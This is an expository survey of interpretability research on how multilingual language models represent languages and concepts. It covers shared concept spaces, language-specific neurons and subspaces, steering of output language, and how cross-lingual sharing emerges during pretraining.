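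They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages, including Russian, Hindi and Arabic, for a total of 54 prompts. For each neuron that contributed to the answers, they calculated how well it distinguished one language, one word or one attribute, such as temperature, from the rest. They examined neurons with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

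Language neurons occurred throughout the model but were most common in the last layers. Neurons for particular words were in the early and middle layers, and neurons for attributes were only in the middle layers. For example, one neuron in layer 14 responded to temperature, for both "hot" and "cold", regardless of language. Some multilingual neurons appeared very early. One in layer 2 responded to cold, and its automatically generated description includes both the German "kalter" and the Spanish "fria".

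Arora and colleagues found hundreds of neurons for languages but only tens for words and attributes. The comparison is slightly uneven because each language had just 6 of the 54 prompts and each attribute had 18, so a neuron was more likely to reach the threshold for a language by chance. They also found no single neuron for "opposite" that worked across all the prompts. The model may spread this operation over many neurons or perform it partly in the attention steps, which their analysis did not break down into units. AUROC does not test causation, so the replication supports Anthropic's account of where the information is more than its account of what causes the answer.

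In ordinary use, models sometimes switch to another language mid-answer, and these errors point to a similar division. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026) traces such switches to small groups of neurons and describes two interacting processes, one that maintains the intended language and one that represents the meaning.

### Shared grammar

Grammar is a harder test than word meaning because it differs more between languages. All of the languages have a way to say "small", but Spanish verbs change with their subject and Chinese verbs don't. A model could share meanings across languages and still handle each language's grammar separately.

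According to Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) showed that models encode grammatical structures common to several languages along the same feature directions. *The Same but Different* (2025) compared English and Chinese and found evidence that models use the same circuit (a set of connected components that together perform a task) for a grammatical process that the languages share.

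It is less clear what happens when languages only partly share a process. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) studied how five families of open models process subject-verb agreement in 29 languages. The present-tense verb changes with the subject in 24 of the languages, while in four, including Chinese, it does not change in the cases tested. English is in between because only the third person singular has a different ending ("I walk", "she walks").

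Their prompts named a verb and a pronoun and left the model to supply the correct form. The experimenters ran a clean prompt, for example with "she", and a corrupted one with "I". They then copied the output of a single attention head from the clean run into the corrupted one. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention step. Let Δ be the model's score for the ending that fits the clean prompt minus its score for the other ending. The effect of a head is

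recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

If Δ is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and patching one head raises it to −2, that head recovers a quarter of the difference. Calculating this fraction for every head gives a map of the heads that matter in each language. Gidi and colleagues correlated the maps of different languages within the same model.

The maps were clearly similar across languages with verb endings, including ones that are not closely related. Languages without such endings have no Δ to recover, so Gidi and colleagues used a looser measure for them, the change in the score of the correct form. On this measure, their maps were much less similar to those of languages with verb endings. English is the most informative case because it allows a comparison within one language, with the same tokenizer and training text. English prompts that required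 the third-person ending produced maps closer to those of the languages with verb endings than other English prompts did. The sharing therefore seems to depend on what the grammar requires, not only on which language the model is processing.

These maps show that the model uses the same heads across languages, but a head could still write different vectors into the residual stream for Spanish and for Russian. Gidi and colleagues partly address this by showing that many of the shared heads attend to the same parts of the prompt, such as the pronoun, in different languages. Rahbar's steering results add evidence about the vectors, since directions for agreement errors worked across languages better than random ones. Both findings are averages. Gidi and colleagues also used only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their results don't show whether it uses the same heads when it fails.

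Directions for grammaticality in general also transfer only partly between languages. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) fitted difference-of-means directions that separate grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, then tested them as probes on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. They counted a probe as successful on a set of sentences if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted on shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points.

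Probes fitted in English succeeded almost as often as probes fitted in the tested language itself in two Llama models, but far less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Li and Kim suggest that multilingual training data explains Llama's better transfer, but Qwen3-4B also handles many languages, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

Even the successful probes fitted within the five languages were weak, averaging 61% accuracy, compared with 67% in English and 50% by chance. Li and Kim also used activations from the last layer, where the three-stage hypothesis predicts the least sharing. The same test in the middle layers might find more transfer. The difference between Llama and Qwen might partly reflect how early each model begins to prepare its output.

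### Is the shared space English?

A model could produce most of these results by translating everything into English internally. In the averaging experiment, the German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words would all be represented as the English "book", so their average would also represent "book" and would work well. The shared space would then be the model's representation of English.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Wendler and colleagues, who examined Llama 2 in 2024 with a tool called the logit lens. A model normally computes a score for each possible next token from the activation h in the last layer, roughly

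score(t) = w_t · h

where w_t is the output vector of token t. The logit lens applies the same calculation to activations from earlier layers, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. As Dumas and colleagues describe the result, the lens gave the English word in the middle layers and the word in the target language only near the end. This happened even when neither the input nor the output was in English. Many readers concluded that the model "thinks in English".

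But the lens measures only how close an activation is to the output vectors of words. Every word belongs to some language, so the lens cannot show that a representation has no language. Suppose the activation contains only the concept "book", and its dot product with the output vector is 10 for the English word and 7 for the Chinese one. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so the lens makes the English word e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as the Chinese one. A modest difference in closeness can therefore make a representation look almost purely English. The lens also misses any part of the activation that is perpendicular to the output vectors, which may be most of what the middle layers use.

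Anthropic's tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests a cause of such a difference. The multilingual features for largeness were active in English, French and Chinese, but they had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French and Chinese equivalents, which depended more on additional language-specific features. English was the default output. The stronger direct effects on English words would be enough to make a logit lens applied to these features favour English.

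A better test is to vary the amount of English in the training data. Harrasse and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the training data, and the other four languages made up the rest in equal parts. All the models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language, so that differences between the models would reflect the training data and not the way words were split.

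They then trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and scored how multilingual each feature was. If p_ℓ is the share of a feature's active sequences that are in language ℓ, the score is

H = −Σ p_ℓ log p_ℓ / log 5

A feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in all five languages, 0.43 if it is active equally often in two and inactive in the others, and 0 if it is active in only one.

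In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model that Harrasse and colleagues did not train, showed the same pattern. A shared space can also form without English, since a model trained only on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese showed the pattern too, with the score peaking in layers 5 and 6.

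The score measures whether languages use the same features, but not whether they use them for the same meaning. A feature that responds to commas in every language would also get a 1. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also traced individual sentences, such as one that lists the seasons, and found groups of multilingual features in the middle layers of models trained on different mixtures. Features for determiners such as "the" remained mostly specific to one language.

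Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a property of the architecture. Their results do not fully support this, because their four-layer models, trained on translated children's stories, showed no rise and fall. Depth, the training text or both must also matter.

One of the three remaining readings of the evidence is the English pivot, in which the middle layers translate other languages into English. The model without English rules this out as a general account of how sharing arises, but it could still hold for models trained mostly on English. Feature overlap is more informative about those models. In the experiments of Harrasse and colleagues, the overlap between English and the other four languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased, while those four overlapped with each other by 89%. If they reached the shared space through English, each should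 overlap with English at least as much as with the other three.

The neutral reading is that the shared space favours no language. The averaging experiment and the synonym replacement fit this well, but neither was designed to detect a preference for English. The rise from 77% to 84% counts against complete neutrality, as does the default route to English words in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Harrasse and colleagues also cite Schut and colleagues (2025), who found that models' internal representations lean towards English whatever the language of the input.

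The third reading is that the shared space mixes all the languages, and those with the most training text have the most influence. Suppose that training on English text alone would give a concept the direction (1, 0), and training on another language alone would give it (0.5, 0.87), so that the cosine between them is 0.5. If the model has to use one direction for both languages, the one with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the two, weighted by each language's share of the text. With equal shares, this mean has a cosine of 0.87 with both directions. With 90% English, its cosine is above 0.99 with the English direction and only 0.58 with the other. On this reading, the shared space can range from neutral to almost entirely English, depending on each language's share of the training text.

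The mixture reading fits the evidence best, since it allows both for sharing without English and for a preference for English that grows with the proportion of English in the training data. But the measured change was much smaller than in this example, and part of the preference seems to arise in the last steps before the output rather than in the shared space. The main gap is that Harrasse and colleagues varied only the proportion of English. If the mixture reading is right, a model trained on 90% Arabic should lean towards Arabic, and directions fitted in Arabic in that model should transfer to other languages better than those fitted in English.

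## The language-specific part of an activation and where it appears

A model with a shared concept space still has to represent the input and output languages. Two of the four parts of an activation, the language offset and the interaction, depend on the language. Only the interaction can rotate a concept direction, so the relative size of the two parts matters.

### How much of an activation depends on the language

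Mathewson measured both parts in the encoder of the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a translation model. The encoder is a stack of 12 layers that reads the input and passes its activations to a separate decoder. It never has to write words, and its training rewards representing translations of the same sentence similarly, so the shares below may be quite different in a language model such as Llama.

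| Input | Concept effect | Language offset | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| The word in an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

In the second condition, each word filled the gap in "I saw a … near the river", so the Spanish input for "dog" would be "I saw a perro near the river". Mathewson read only the activations at the inserted word. Attention had already mixed in information from the surrounding words, which were the same English words for all 135 languages, and the offset had almost disappeared. The offset evidently depends on the neighbouring text as well as on the word, so a sentence entirely in Spanish might well have a large offset.

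The interaction hardly changed, and we can use its size to predict how closely concept directions agree. The offset cancels when we take the direction from one word to another in the same language, so the direction's shared fraction a should be about 44.7 / (44.7 + 29.6) = 0.60 for single words and 0.67 in the English sentence. The cosine between one language's direction and the average over all languages should be √a, which is 0.78 for single words and 0.82 in the sentence. Mathewson measured this cosine directly for 22 pairs of words, such as "fire" and "water", and found an average of 0.84. So even in a model built for translation, about 30% of a typical direction's squared length is specific to the language.

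Some of that 30% may have little to do with how the model encodes the language. Each word occurs only once per language, so the interaction also includes the effects of mistranslations and ambiguities. English words with several meanings, such as "bark", "lie" and "fly", were among those whose translations had the least similar activations.

### From offsets to a language subspace

The language subspace is the set of directions along which the language offsets differ. For L languages, it has at most L − 1 dimensions. In the Paris example, it is the line through the English mean (3.5, 1) and the Spanish mean (9, 5.5), with unit direction (0.77, 0.63).

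With more languages, researchers find the subspace by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular patterns and ranks them by how much of the matrix each one accounts for. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, apply it separately at each layer:

1. Average the activations of many texts in each language, giving the means m₁, …, m_L.
2. Subtract the overall average of these means from each one, and make the results the columns of a matrix W.
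3. Decompose W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one, starting with the one along which the languages differ most.
4. Keep the first r columns of U. They span the language subspace.

Their version then recomputes the overall average so that it is perpendicular to the subspace, but this does not change the subspace itself.

Step 1 averages away the individual texts, so this method finds only stable offsets. Punglia and colleagues compared it with a second method that keeps the texts separate. For each of thousands of maths problems, they took the activations for the problem in eleven languages, subtracted the average of the eleven from each, and scaled the remainders to length one. They then found the directions along which the remainders varied most. Each remainder contains the offset and the interaction for that problem, so the second method can pick up a direction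 along which translation often moves activations, even if the movements average out to zero. It can also find more than ten dimensions, the most the first method can find with eleven languages.

They fitted both subspaces on machine translations of 7,500 competition problems, using four open models with 7–9 billion parameters. To see how much of the effect of translation each subspace captured, they took the difference v between the activations for one problem in two languages and computed

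ρ = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

The measure is the fraction of the difference's squared length that lies in the subspace. The test used 250 professionally translated school-level problems. At the layer where ten dimensions captured the least, the mean-based subspace captured 24–45% of the difference, depending on the model, and the translation-based subspace captured 30–46%.

Ten dimensions are enough to hold every difference between eleven language means. So at these layers, the offset measured on the competition problems accounted for less than half of the change in activations when a school problem changed language. The mean-based subspace captured more of the change, 42–59%, on competition problems left out of the fitting, which suggests that the offset depends partly on the kind of text. The result is similar for single words in NLLB-200, where the offset accounts for 25.7 / (25.7 + 29.6) = 46% of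 the squared difference between two translations.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the translation-based subspace captured 48% of the translation difference with ten dimensions and 74% with a hundred, while a hundred random dimensions captured 2.8%. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, and Punglia and colleagues also used the ten directions along which the activations varied most, found without any information about language. In two of the four models, these captured slightly more of the translation difference than the mean-based subspace did (26.5% against 24.0%, and 34.6% against 32.8%). The differences between languages therefore lie largely along directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

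### Overlap between languages and concepts

In the ideal space that Bafna and colleagues constructed, languages and concepts use separate dimensions. They also checked whether trained models come close to this ideal. They trained four-layer encoders on up to 100 languages and built a language subspace from the differences between translations and a concept subspace from the differences between texts in the same language. From each, they kept the strongest directions, enough to account for 20% of the variation, and computed

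overlap = (c − e) / (1 − e)

where c is the average squared cosine between the best-matching directions of the two subspaces, and e is the value expected for random subspaces of the same sizes. An overlap of 0 is what chance would give, and 1 means that the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger.

The overlap between languages and concepts is reportedly generally high, whatever the number of languages, including in models that kept their quality as languages were added. Larger models may separate the two better. Keeping only the strongest directions may also exaggerate the overlap, because languages and concepts could share a few dominant directions and differ in the rest.

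Bafna and colleagues also found that the language subspace was larger than in the ideal construction, with up to half of the available dimensions by their measure. Mathewson estimates far fewer for NLLB-200, about 13 effective dimensions for the language offsets and 39 for the concepts, out of 1,024. The two results are compatible because Bafna and colleagues included the interactions and used a measure that gives weak directions more weight.

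Overlap makes it risky to remove the language from an activation, as the Paris example shows. Subtracting each language's mean is safe. It moves the English statements to (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0) and the Spanish ones to (2, 1.5) and (−2, −1.5). True and false statements are still 5 units apart in both languages, and a single threshold of 0 now works for both. Ablating the language direction (0.77, 0.63) instead would remove nearly all the information about truth in Spanish, because the Spanish truth direction (4, 3) is almost parallel to that direction. True and false statements would be only 0.2 units apart in Spanish, compared with 3.2 in English.

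Subtracting each language's mean requires the classes to be equally balanced in each language. If most of the Spanish statements were true, the Spanish mean would contain some of the truth direction, and subtracting it would shift the Spanish scores. In NLLB-200, the subtraction helped separate different concepts. For single words, the average distance between different concepts was only 1.15 times the average distance between translations of the same concept. After Mathewson subtracted each language's mean, the ratio rose to 2.46.

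### What removing the subspace changes

Punglia and colleagues ablated the ten-dimensional subspaces and tested whether a probe could still tell which of the eleven languages a problem was in. Ablating the mean-based subspace reduced the accuracy of a probe trained on the intact activations from 100% to 24–36% in three of the models, though only to 95% in the fourth, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. But a new probe trained on the ablated activations was at least 99.7% accurate in every condition.

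The old probe had relied on directions along which the activations no longer varied after the ablation, while the new one could use any remaining differences between languages. Some differences must have remained, because a logistic regression could have done no better than chance if the ablation had made all eleven language means equal. The subspace came from competition problems but the test used school problems, whose language offsets probably lie partly outside that subspace.

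Ablating the ten directions of greatest variation, chosen without language labels, also lowered the old probe's accuracy, to 19–36% in the same three models. The drop is therefore not specific to language subspaces either.

Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025 that language-specific variation in the middle layers interferes with reasoning, and that suppressing it there and amplifying it in the later layers would help. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of this edit on Qwen2.5-7B, changing the activations only while the model read the prompt. They counted how many answers were correct, in the language of the question, or both.

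| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten dimensions, weaker edit | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One dimension, standard edit | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The edit that produced the most correct answers also made the model answer in a language other than the question's in about a fifth of cases. Only three of the 37 edits increased the number of answers that were both correct and in the question's language. The largest increase was 1.6 percentage points, but the true gain may be smaller because Punglia and colleagues selected that edit on the same problems they used to measure it.

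They reproduced the trade-off by changing only the prompt, without editing the activations. When they replaced the worked examples and the answer cue with Chinese ones, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions in nine other languages rose by 3.4 points, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell by 95 points. So when editing the language subspace raises accuracy, the model may only have switched to a language in which it does better.

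The switch is avoidable. When the prompt combined English examples with an explicit request to answer in the language of the question, the accuracy of another of the models, GLM-Z1-9B, rose from 70.8% with an ordinary prompt to 74.6%. Its share of answers in the right language rose from 94.5% to 97.0%.

### Where in the model the language-specific part appears

Studies of individual layers seem to disagree about where language information appears. Some find it in every layer, others at both ends of the model, and others mainly in the late layers.

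In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes to tell English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese apart at every layer of six models. Average accuracy was about 20%, which is chance, at the embeddings and 93–99.8% after the first layer. Kim and Lee report that it then stayed above 90%, which is a fair summary of five of the models, although Chinese was harder in two of them. In the sixth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy at the last layer was 88% overall and only 59% for Chinese.

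The jump at the first layer is probably weak evidence of how models separate languages. Kim and Lee read the activation at the last token of each sentence. Before the first attention step, that activation contains only the token itself, which is often a full stop. The first layer adds information from the rest of the sentence, and a few common words are enough to identify the language.

Other methods show more change between layers. In the experiments by Punglia and colleagues, the ten-dimensional subspaces captured the largest fraction of the differences between translations at the two ends of the model and the smallest at 51–67% of its depth. This fits, but only indirectly, with the cross-layer transcoder results, in which translations shared the fewest features at the two ends. A low captured fraction means that the differences follow a common pattern less closely, not that they are small.

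Studies that look for individual units dedicated to one language find them mainly in the later layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of controlling the output language in 32 languages, reports that language-specific neurons in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were most common in layers 24–28. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a sparse autoencoder, which is like a transcoder but reconstructs its own input instead of imitating a computation. Of about two million features in the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, 540 were specific to one of 15 languages, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features common to at least nine of the languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

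These results disagree partly because the methods count different things. Andrylie and colleagues kept only features that were active in at least 98% of the examples in some language. A feature in an early layer that responds to a particular French suffix would be specific to French but active in too few examples to qualify, so their method could miss much of the language-specific processing near the input.

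The more general reason is that a probe can identify a language almost perfectly from a tiny part of the activation. Suppose that 4,096 coordinates each vary with a standard deviation of 1 within a language, and that the means of two equally common languages are 10 units apart. The difference between the languages then accounts for 25 of the 4,121 units of variance, or 0.6%. Yet each mean is 5 standard deviations from the midpoint between them, so a probe would misclassify fewer than one text in a million. The gap between the means could double or shrink by a third from one layer to the next with almost no effect on the probe's accuracy. So a probe can be highly accurate at every layer even if the language-specific part shrinks in the middle layers and grows again later.

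A direction that a probe can use to identify a language also need not push the model towards words of that language. Kim and Lee compared the probes' language directions with the output vectors of all tokens and assigned each token to the closest direction. Even at the layer where the most tokens were assigned to the French direction, about 1% of those tokens were recognisably French. The true share must be higher, because the test recognised French tokens only by characters such as accented letters. But if the direction mainly promoted French words, the measured share should still have been much higher.

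Most experiments use text in a single language, so they cannot separate the language a model is reading from the one it is about to write. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, partly separated the two with sentences that began in one language and ended with a noun in another. After a Spanish beginning, features for Spanish became more active on French and Korean nouns, and features for French and Korean became less active. Both changes were larger in the deeper layers, where the features seem to depend more on the language of the surrounding text, which is usually also the language of the next word, than on the language of the current word.

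The NLLB-200 encoder that Mathewson studied is a useful comparison because it does not produce output words. The similarity between translations rose from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.86 in the eleventh, then fell only to 0.80 in the last. Pronouns and verbs accounted for most of the fall, while nouns such as "rain" and "dog" did not diverge at all. This fits the idea that ordinary language models use much of the language-specific part in their late layers to produce output, though NLLB-200 differs from them in many other ways.

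### Controlling the output language

If language offsets influence the output, adding the difference between two of them should change the language a model writes in. *CLaS-Bench* tests this with 70 open-ended questions, which native speakers checked in each of the 32 languages. A method has to make the model answer in a given target language, whatever the language of the question. Its score is the harmonic mean of two rates,

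S = 2FR / (F + R)

where F is the share of answers in the target language and R is their average relevance to the question, as judged by another language model. A method that produces fluent but irrelevant French gets a low score.

The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Average of 32 languages | French | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the difference between language means | 84.5 | 96.4 | 15.6 |
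| Changing language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 96.5 | 20.8 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 66.8 | 68.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 66.6 | 64.5 |
| Adding probe weights | 48.6 | 89.7 | 5.8 |
| Adding the difference between means of autoencoder features | 42.3 | 64.6 | 6.2 |

Steering with the difference of means worked best overall, so the offsets do affect the output language. As with truth, the direction a probe uses to read a property worked less well for steering. The autoencoder was at a disadvantage because it was available for only five layers and its training data may have covered some languages poorly.

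The model could usually answer in Maltese when asked to, but adding the Maltese offset rarely made it do so. Scores for Tibetan and Georgian were also much lower with the offset than with an instruction. Failing to steer the model towards a language is therefore not evidence that it cannot write in that language.

Steering also worked in early layers, even though most language-specific neurons are in late ones. In the early layers, a strength of 1 was enough for scores above 80, while the best strength around layer 20 was 5. Stronger steering made the answers incoherent in early layers but did little harm in late ones. Early steering affects everything that later layers compute, including the content of the answer, whereas late steering acts closer to the choice of words.

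Deng and colleagues tested whether models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families depend on language-specific features by ablating the two features most specific to each of several languages. Ablating a language's features made the models much worse at predicting text in that language but hardly any worse in the others. In some layers, ablating two French features together worsened the prediction of French text by more than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that either feature can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

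Some language features overlap between languages. In some layers, one of the two French features was also among the top two for Spanish, and ablating it damaged Spanish as well. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was most active on Chinese text, with an average activation of 16.5, but also reached 4.7 on Japanese and 2.5 on Korean. It was inactive on English and French.

Andrylie and colleagues found that adding language features can switch the output language of Llama 3.2 1B when it writes without a prompt. When the model wrote code, it often put the comments and quoted text in the target language but kept the programming commands in English. Stronger steering produced the target language more often, but it also produced more incoherent text.

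Deng and colleagues reduced the side effects by using the features to choose which tokens to change. To move a text from French to Japanese, they added the difference between the language means only at tokens where a French feature was active. They did this in three consecutive layers and compared it with adding the difference at every token in one layer. Across three models and nine target languages, the selective method continued the text in the target language 72–97% of the time, compared with 76–95% for the simpler method. It had the higher success rate for most combinations of model and language, and usually did less damage to the model's predictions in other languages. But in Llama-3.1-8B, its success rate for Thai was 78%, compared with 88% for the simpler method.

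## How shared representations form during pretraining and with scale

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a task that doesn't directly reward similar activations for "dog" and "perro". A model could in principle learn English and Spanish separately. To find out why most models don't, researchers have examined models partway through training and trained small models under controlled conditions.

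### Five possible causes

The explanations in the literature fall into five groups, and several of them could be right at once.

| Cause | How it could lead to sharing | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | One representation for two languages takes less room than two | Sharing grows during training and is greater in smaller models |
| Shared tokens | Names, numerals and loanwords have the same embedding in both languages and draw other words together | Sharing falls if the vocabularies do not overlap |
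| Similar structure | Similar grammars produce similar patterns of words | Related languages share more |
| Parallel text | A common representation helps to predict a translation from the original | Sharing rises with the amount of parallel text |
| A common world | Texts in every language describe the same things | Models trained separately on different languages become alike |

The capacity explanation is the most specific about when shared representations form. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) argue that a model first represents each language separately, then merges these representations when it runs short of capacity.

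### Sharing at successive checkpoints

Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Much of the early work used BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 natural languages. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, studied versions with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. For each grammatical feature, such as number or gender, they identified the 50 activation coordinates that best encoded it in each language, then counted how many two languages shared.

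They expected this overlap to rise steadily, but in the two smaller models it fell almost to zero at one late checkpoint. Those checkpoints also performed worse in English, so the files may be faulty. Riemenschneider and Frank excluded four BLOOM checkpoints that appeared to be corrupted. The overlap still correlated at 0.53–0.72 across language pairs with how well a model fine-tuned on an English task did the same task in another language.

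In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used a finer series of 26 checkpoints from EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens of mainly European languages. At each checkpoint, they repeated Dumas and colleagues' averaging experiment. They used up to 42 source prompts for one noun, such as "mill", and a target prompt that asked for a translation of another, such as the French or Estonian word for "skirt", into English, Russian or Chinese. They tested 256 noun pairs and counted a success only if the model produced the whole expected word.

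For most pairs of languages, even early in training, the model produced "mill" in the output language at least as often as when it translated "mill" normally. For comparison, Körner and colleagues inserted activations from a prompt in which the model only had to copy an English word. If the model built an English concept space first and a shared one later, these English activations should have worked earlier in training than the multilingual averages. They had a small early lead when the output was English, but the averages did as well or better throughout training when the output was Russian or Chinese.

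The output language mattered more than the input language. The averages helped most when the output was in English, which made up half of the training data for most of the run, then Chinese (3–4%), and least in Russian (2–3%). Some of the Russian shortfall was grammatical, since many of the errors were the right word with the wrong ending.

Native speakers then examined the outputs, and their labels indicate that some of the gains in accuracy do not show that the model became better at translating. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model normally translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged activation it gave "attorney", which counts as correct in the dataset. The word is not ambiguous in the other languages, so averaging over them leaves only the shared sense. The averages also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" instead of translating it as "tower".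 Most of the wrong answers were close, such as "dress" for "skirt", and the proportion of completely wrong ones was stable or fell during training.

Translation improved again in the last tenth of training, especially for languages with less data. Körner and colleagues suggest it improved because the parallel text now linked many languages directly instead of mostly through English. But the share of high-quality text rose from 9% to 34% at the same point, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

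The first EuroLLM checkpoint is early only relative to the full training run. It comes about 1% of the way through, after about 48 billion tokens. Even Estonian, at around 1% of the data, would have had about half a billion tokens by then. The model could have represented each language separately at first and stopped doing so before this checkpoint.

BLOOM's checkpoints suggest that it did. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared the 1-billion-parameter version after 6, 55 and 341 billion training tokens. It used a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but fits one set of features to several checkpoints, so that researchers can follow a feature over time. The paper measured a feature's importance by estimating how much setting it to zero would harm the model's ability to choose the correct verb form.

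After 6 billion training tokens, many of the important features were specific to one language, such as a feature for the main verb in English, and several of the multilingual features responded to punctuation. Multilingual features for more abstract grammar became more common later. The languages' ten most important features overlapped more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy had hardly changed, so sharing can keep growing after a model has learned a task. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi shared responded to punctuation.

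Copying is another early stage. EuroLLM copied English words reliably by its second checkpoint and at first tended to copy even when prompted to translate. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that copying also came before translation in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on nine languages. Its 200 checkpoints are 185 million tokens apart and cover only the first 37 billion tokens, which the EuroLLM checkpoints miss.

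### Models trained separately

If a common world is enough to produce sharing, models that have never seen each other's language should still come to resemble each other. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with small models that had each been trained on one of nine languages. The main set had 125 million parameters and 1,000 MB of text per language. Zhou and colleagues gave the models translations of the same sentences and compared their activations with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

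CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X and Y is the activation for one sentence minus the mean, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is high when sentences that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. On the FLORES sentences, CKA averaged 0.78 across the 36 language pairs, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were paired at random. For five larger models from different research groups, with 1–1.5 billion parameters, it averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for random pairs.

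Languages with similar syntax also tend to have more similar representations. The CKA score was 0.82 for English and German but only 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and the correlation between CKA and syntactic distance was −0.64.

CKA ignores rotations, so these results do not mean that the models share concept directions. Suppose we rotate the Spanish activations in the Paris example by a quarter turn. The Spanish truth direction moves from (4, 3) to (−3, 4), and its cosine with the English direction (5, 0) drops from 0.8 to −0.6, but the CKA between the English and Spanish activations does not change. We have no reason to expect two separately trained models to have the same orientation, so a direction from one must be converted before it is useful in the other.

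Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for the rotation W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖. The solution is W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. They fitted W on about 4,000 sentences and tested it on the remaining thousand. After rotation, the closest activation in the other model belonged to the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation.

The rotated activations also affected the other model's output. When the researchers inserted the English model's rotated activation for one country into a German prompt about the capital of another, the first country's capital became more likely in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for the German model's own activation and about 50% for random activations. Across the five target languages tested, the rate for rotated activations was 66–85%. This is a lenient test, because the probability can rise without the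 German model outputting that capital.

Languages describe the same world and have similar structure, which can explain why their concepts are arranged in similar ways, but not why a multilingual model can use an English direction on Spanish text without rotating it. Something in joint training must also align the two arrangements.

### Shared tokens and fairer tokenizers

Shared tokens are one possible cause of shared representations, since a name such as "Batman" starts from the same embedding in both languages. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 bilingual models with 85 million parameters each, four for each of six pairs of English with another language. The four models differed in which tokens the two languages shared: all the tokens that occurred in both, only the half with the most similar meanings, only the half with the least similar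 meanings, or none. In the models with no shared tokens, even a comma had a different embedding in each language.

They then fine-tuned each model in English to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested the model on the same task in the second language. Chance accuracy is 33%. Every version scored 75–79% in English.

| Second language | All tokens shared | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | None shared |
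|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |

Without shared tokens, almost nothing transferred between the languages, even though all the models had trained on translated sentences, shuffled so that a sentence rarely appeared next to its translation. Shared content and weights were therefore not enough to align the languages. Tokens with similar meanings in the two languages still had more similar representations in the middle layer than tokens with different meanings, by 0.5–1.0 standard deviations. With full overlap, or with only the similar-meaning tokens shared, the difference was 1.3–5.1 standard deviations.

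Sharing a token can also create false matches. When the only tokens English shared with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili were the half with different meanings, the models represented those tokens as more alike across languages than the tokens with similar meanings.

It is unclear how far this extends to large models. Kallini and colleagues cite 2020 experiments where removing the overlap made little difference to encoder models. Their own models are far smaller than current ones and had much less opportunity to learn the correspondence in other ways.

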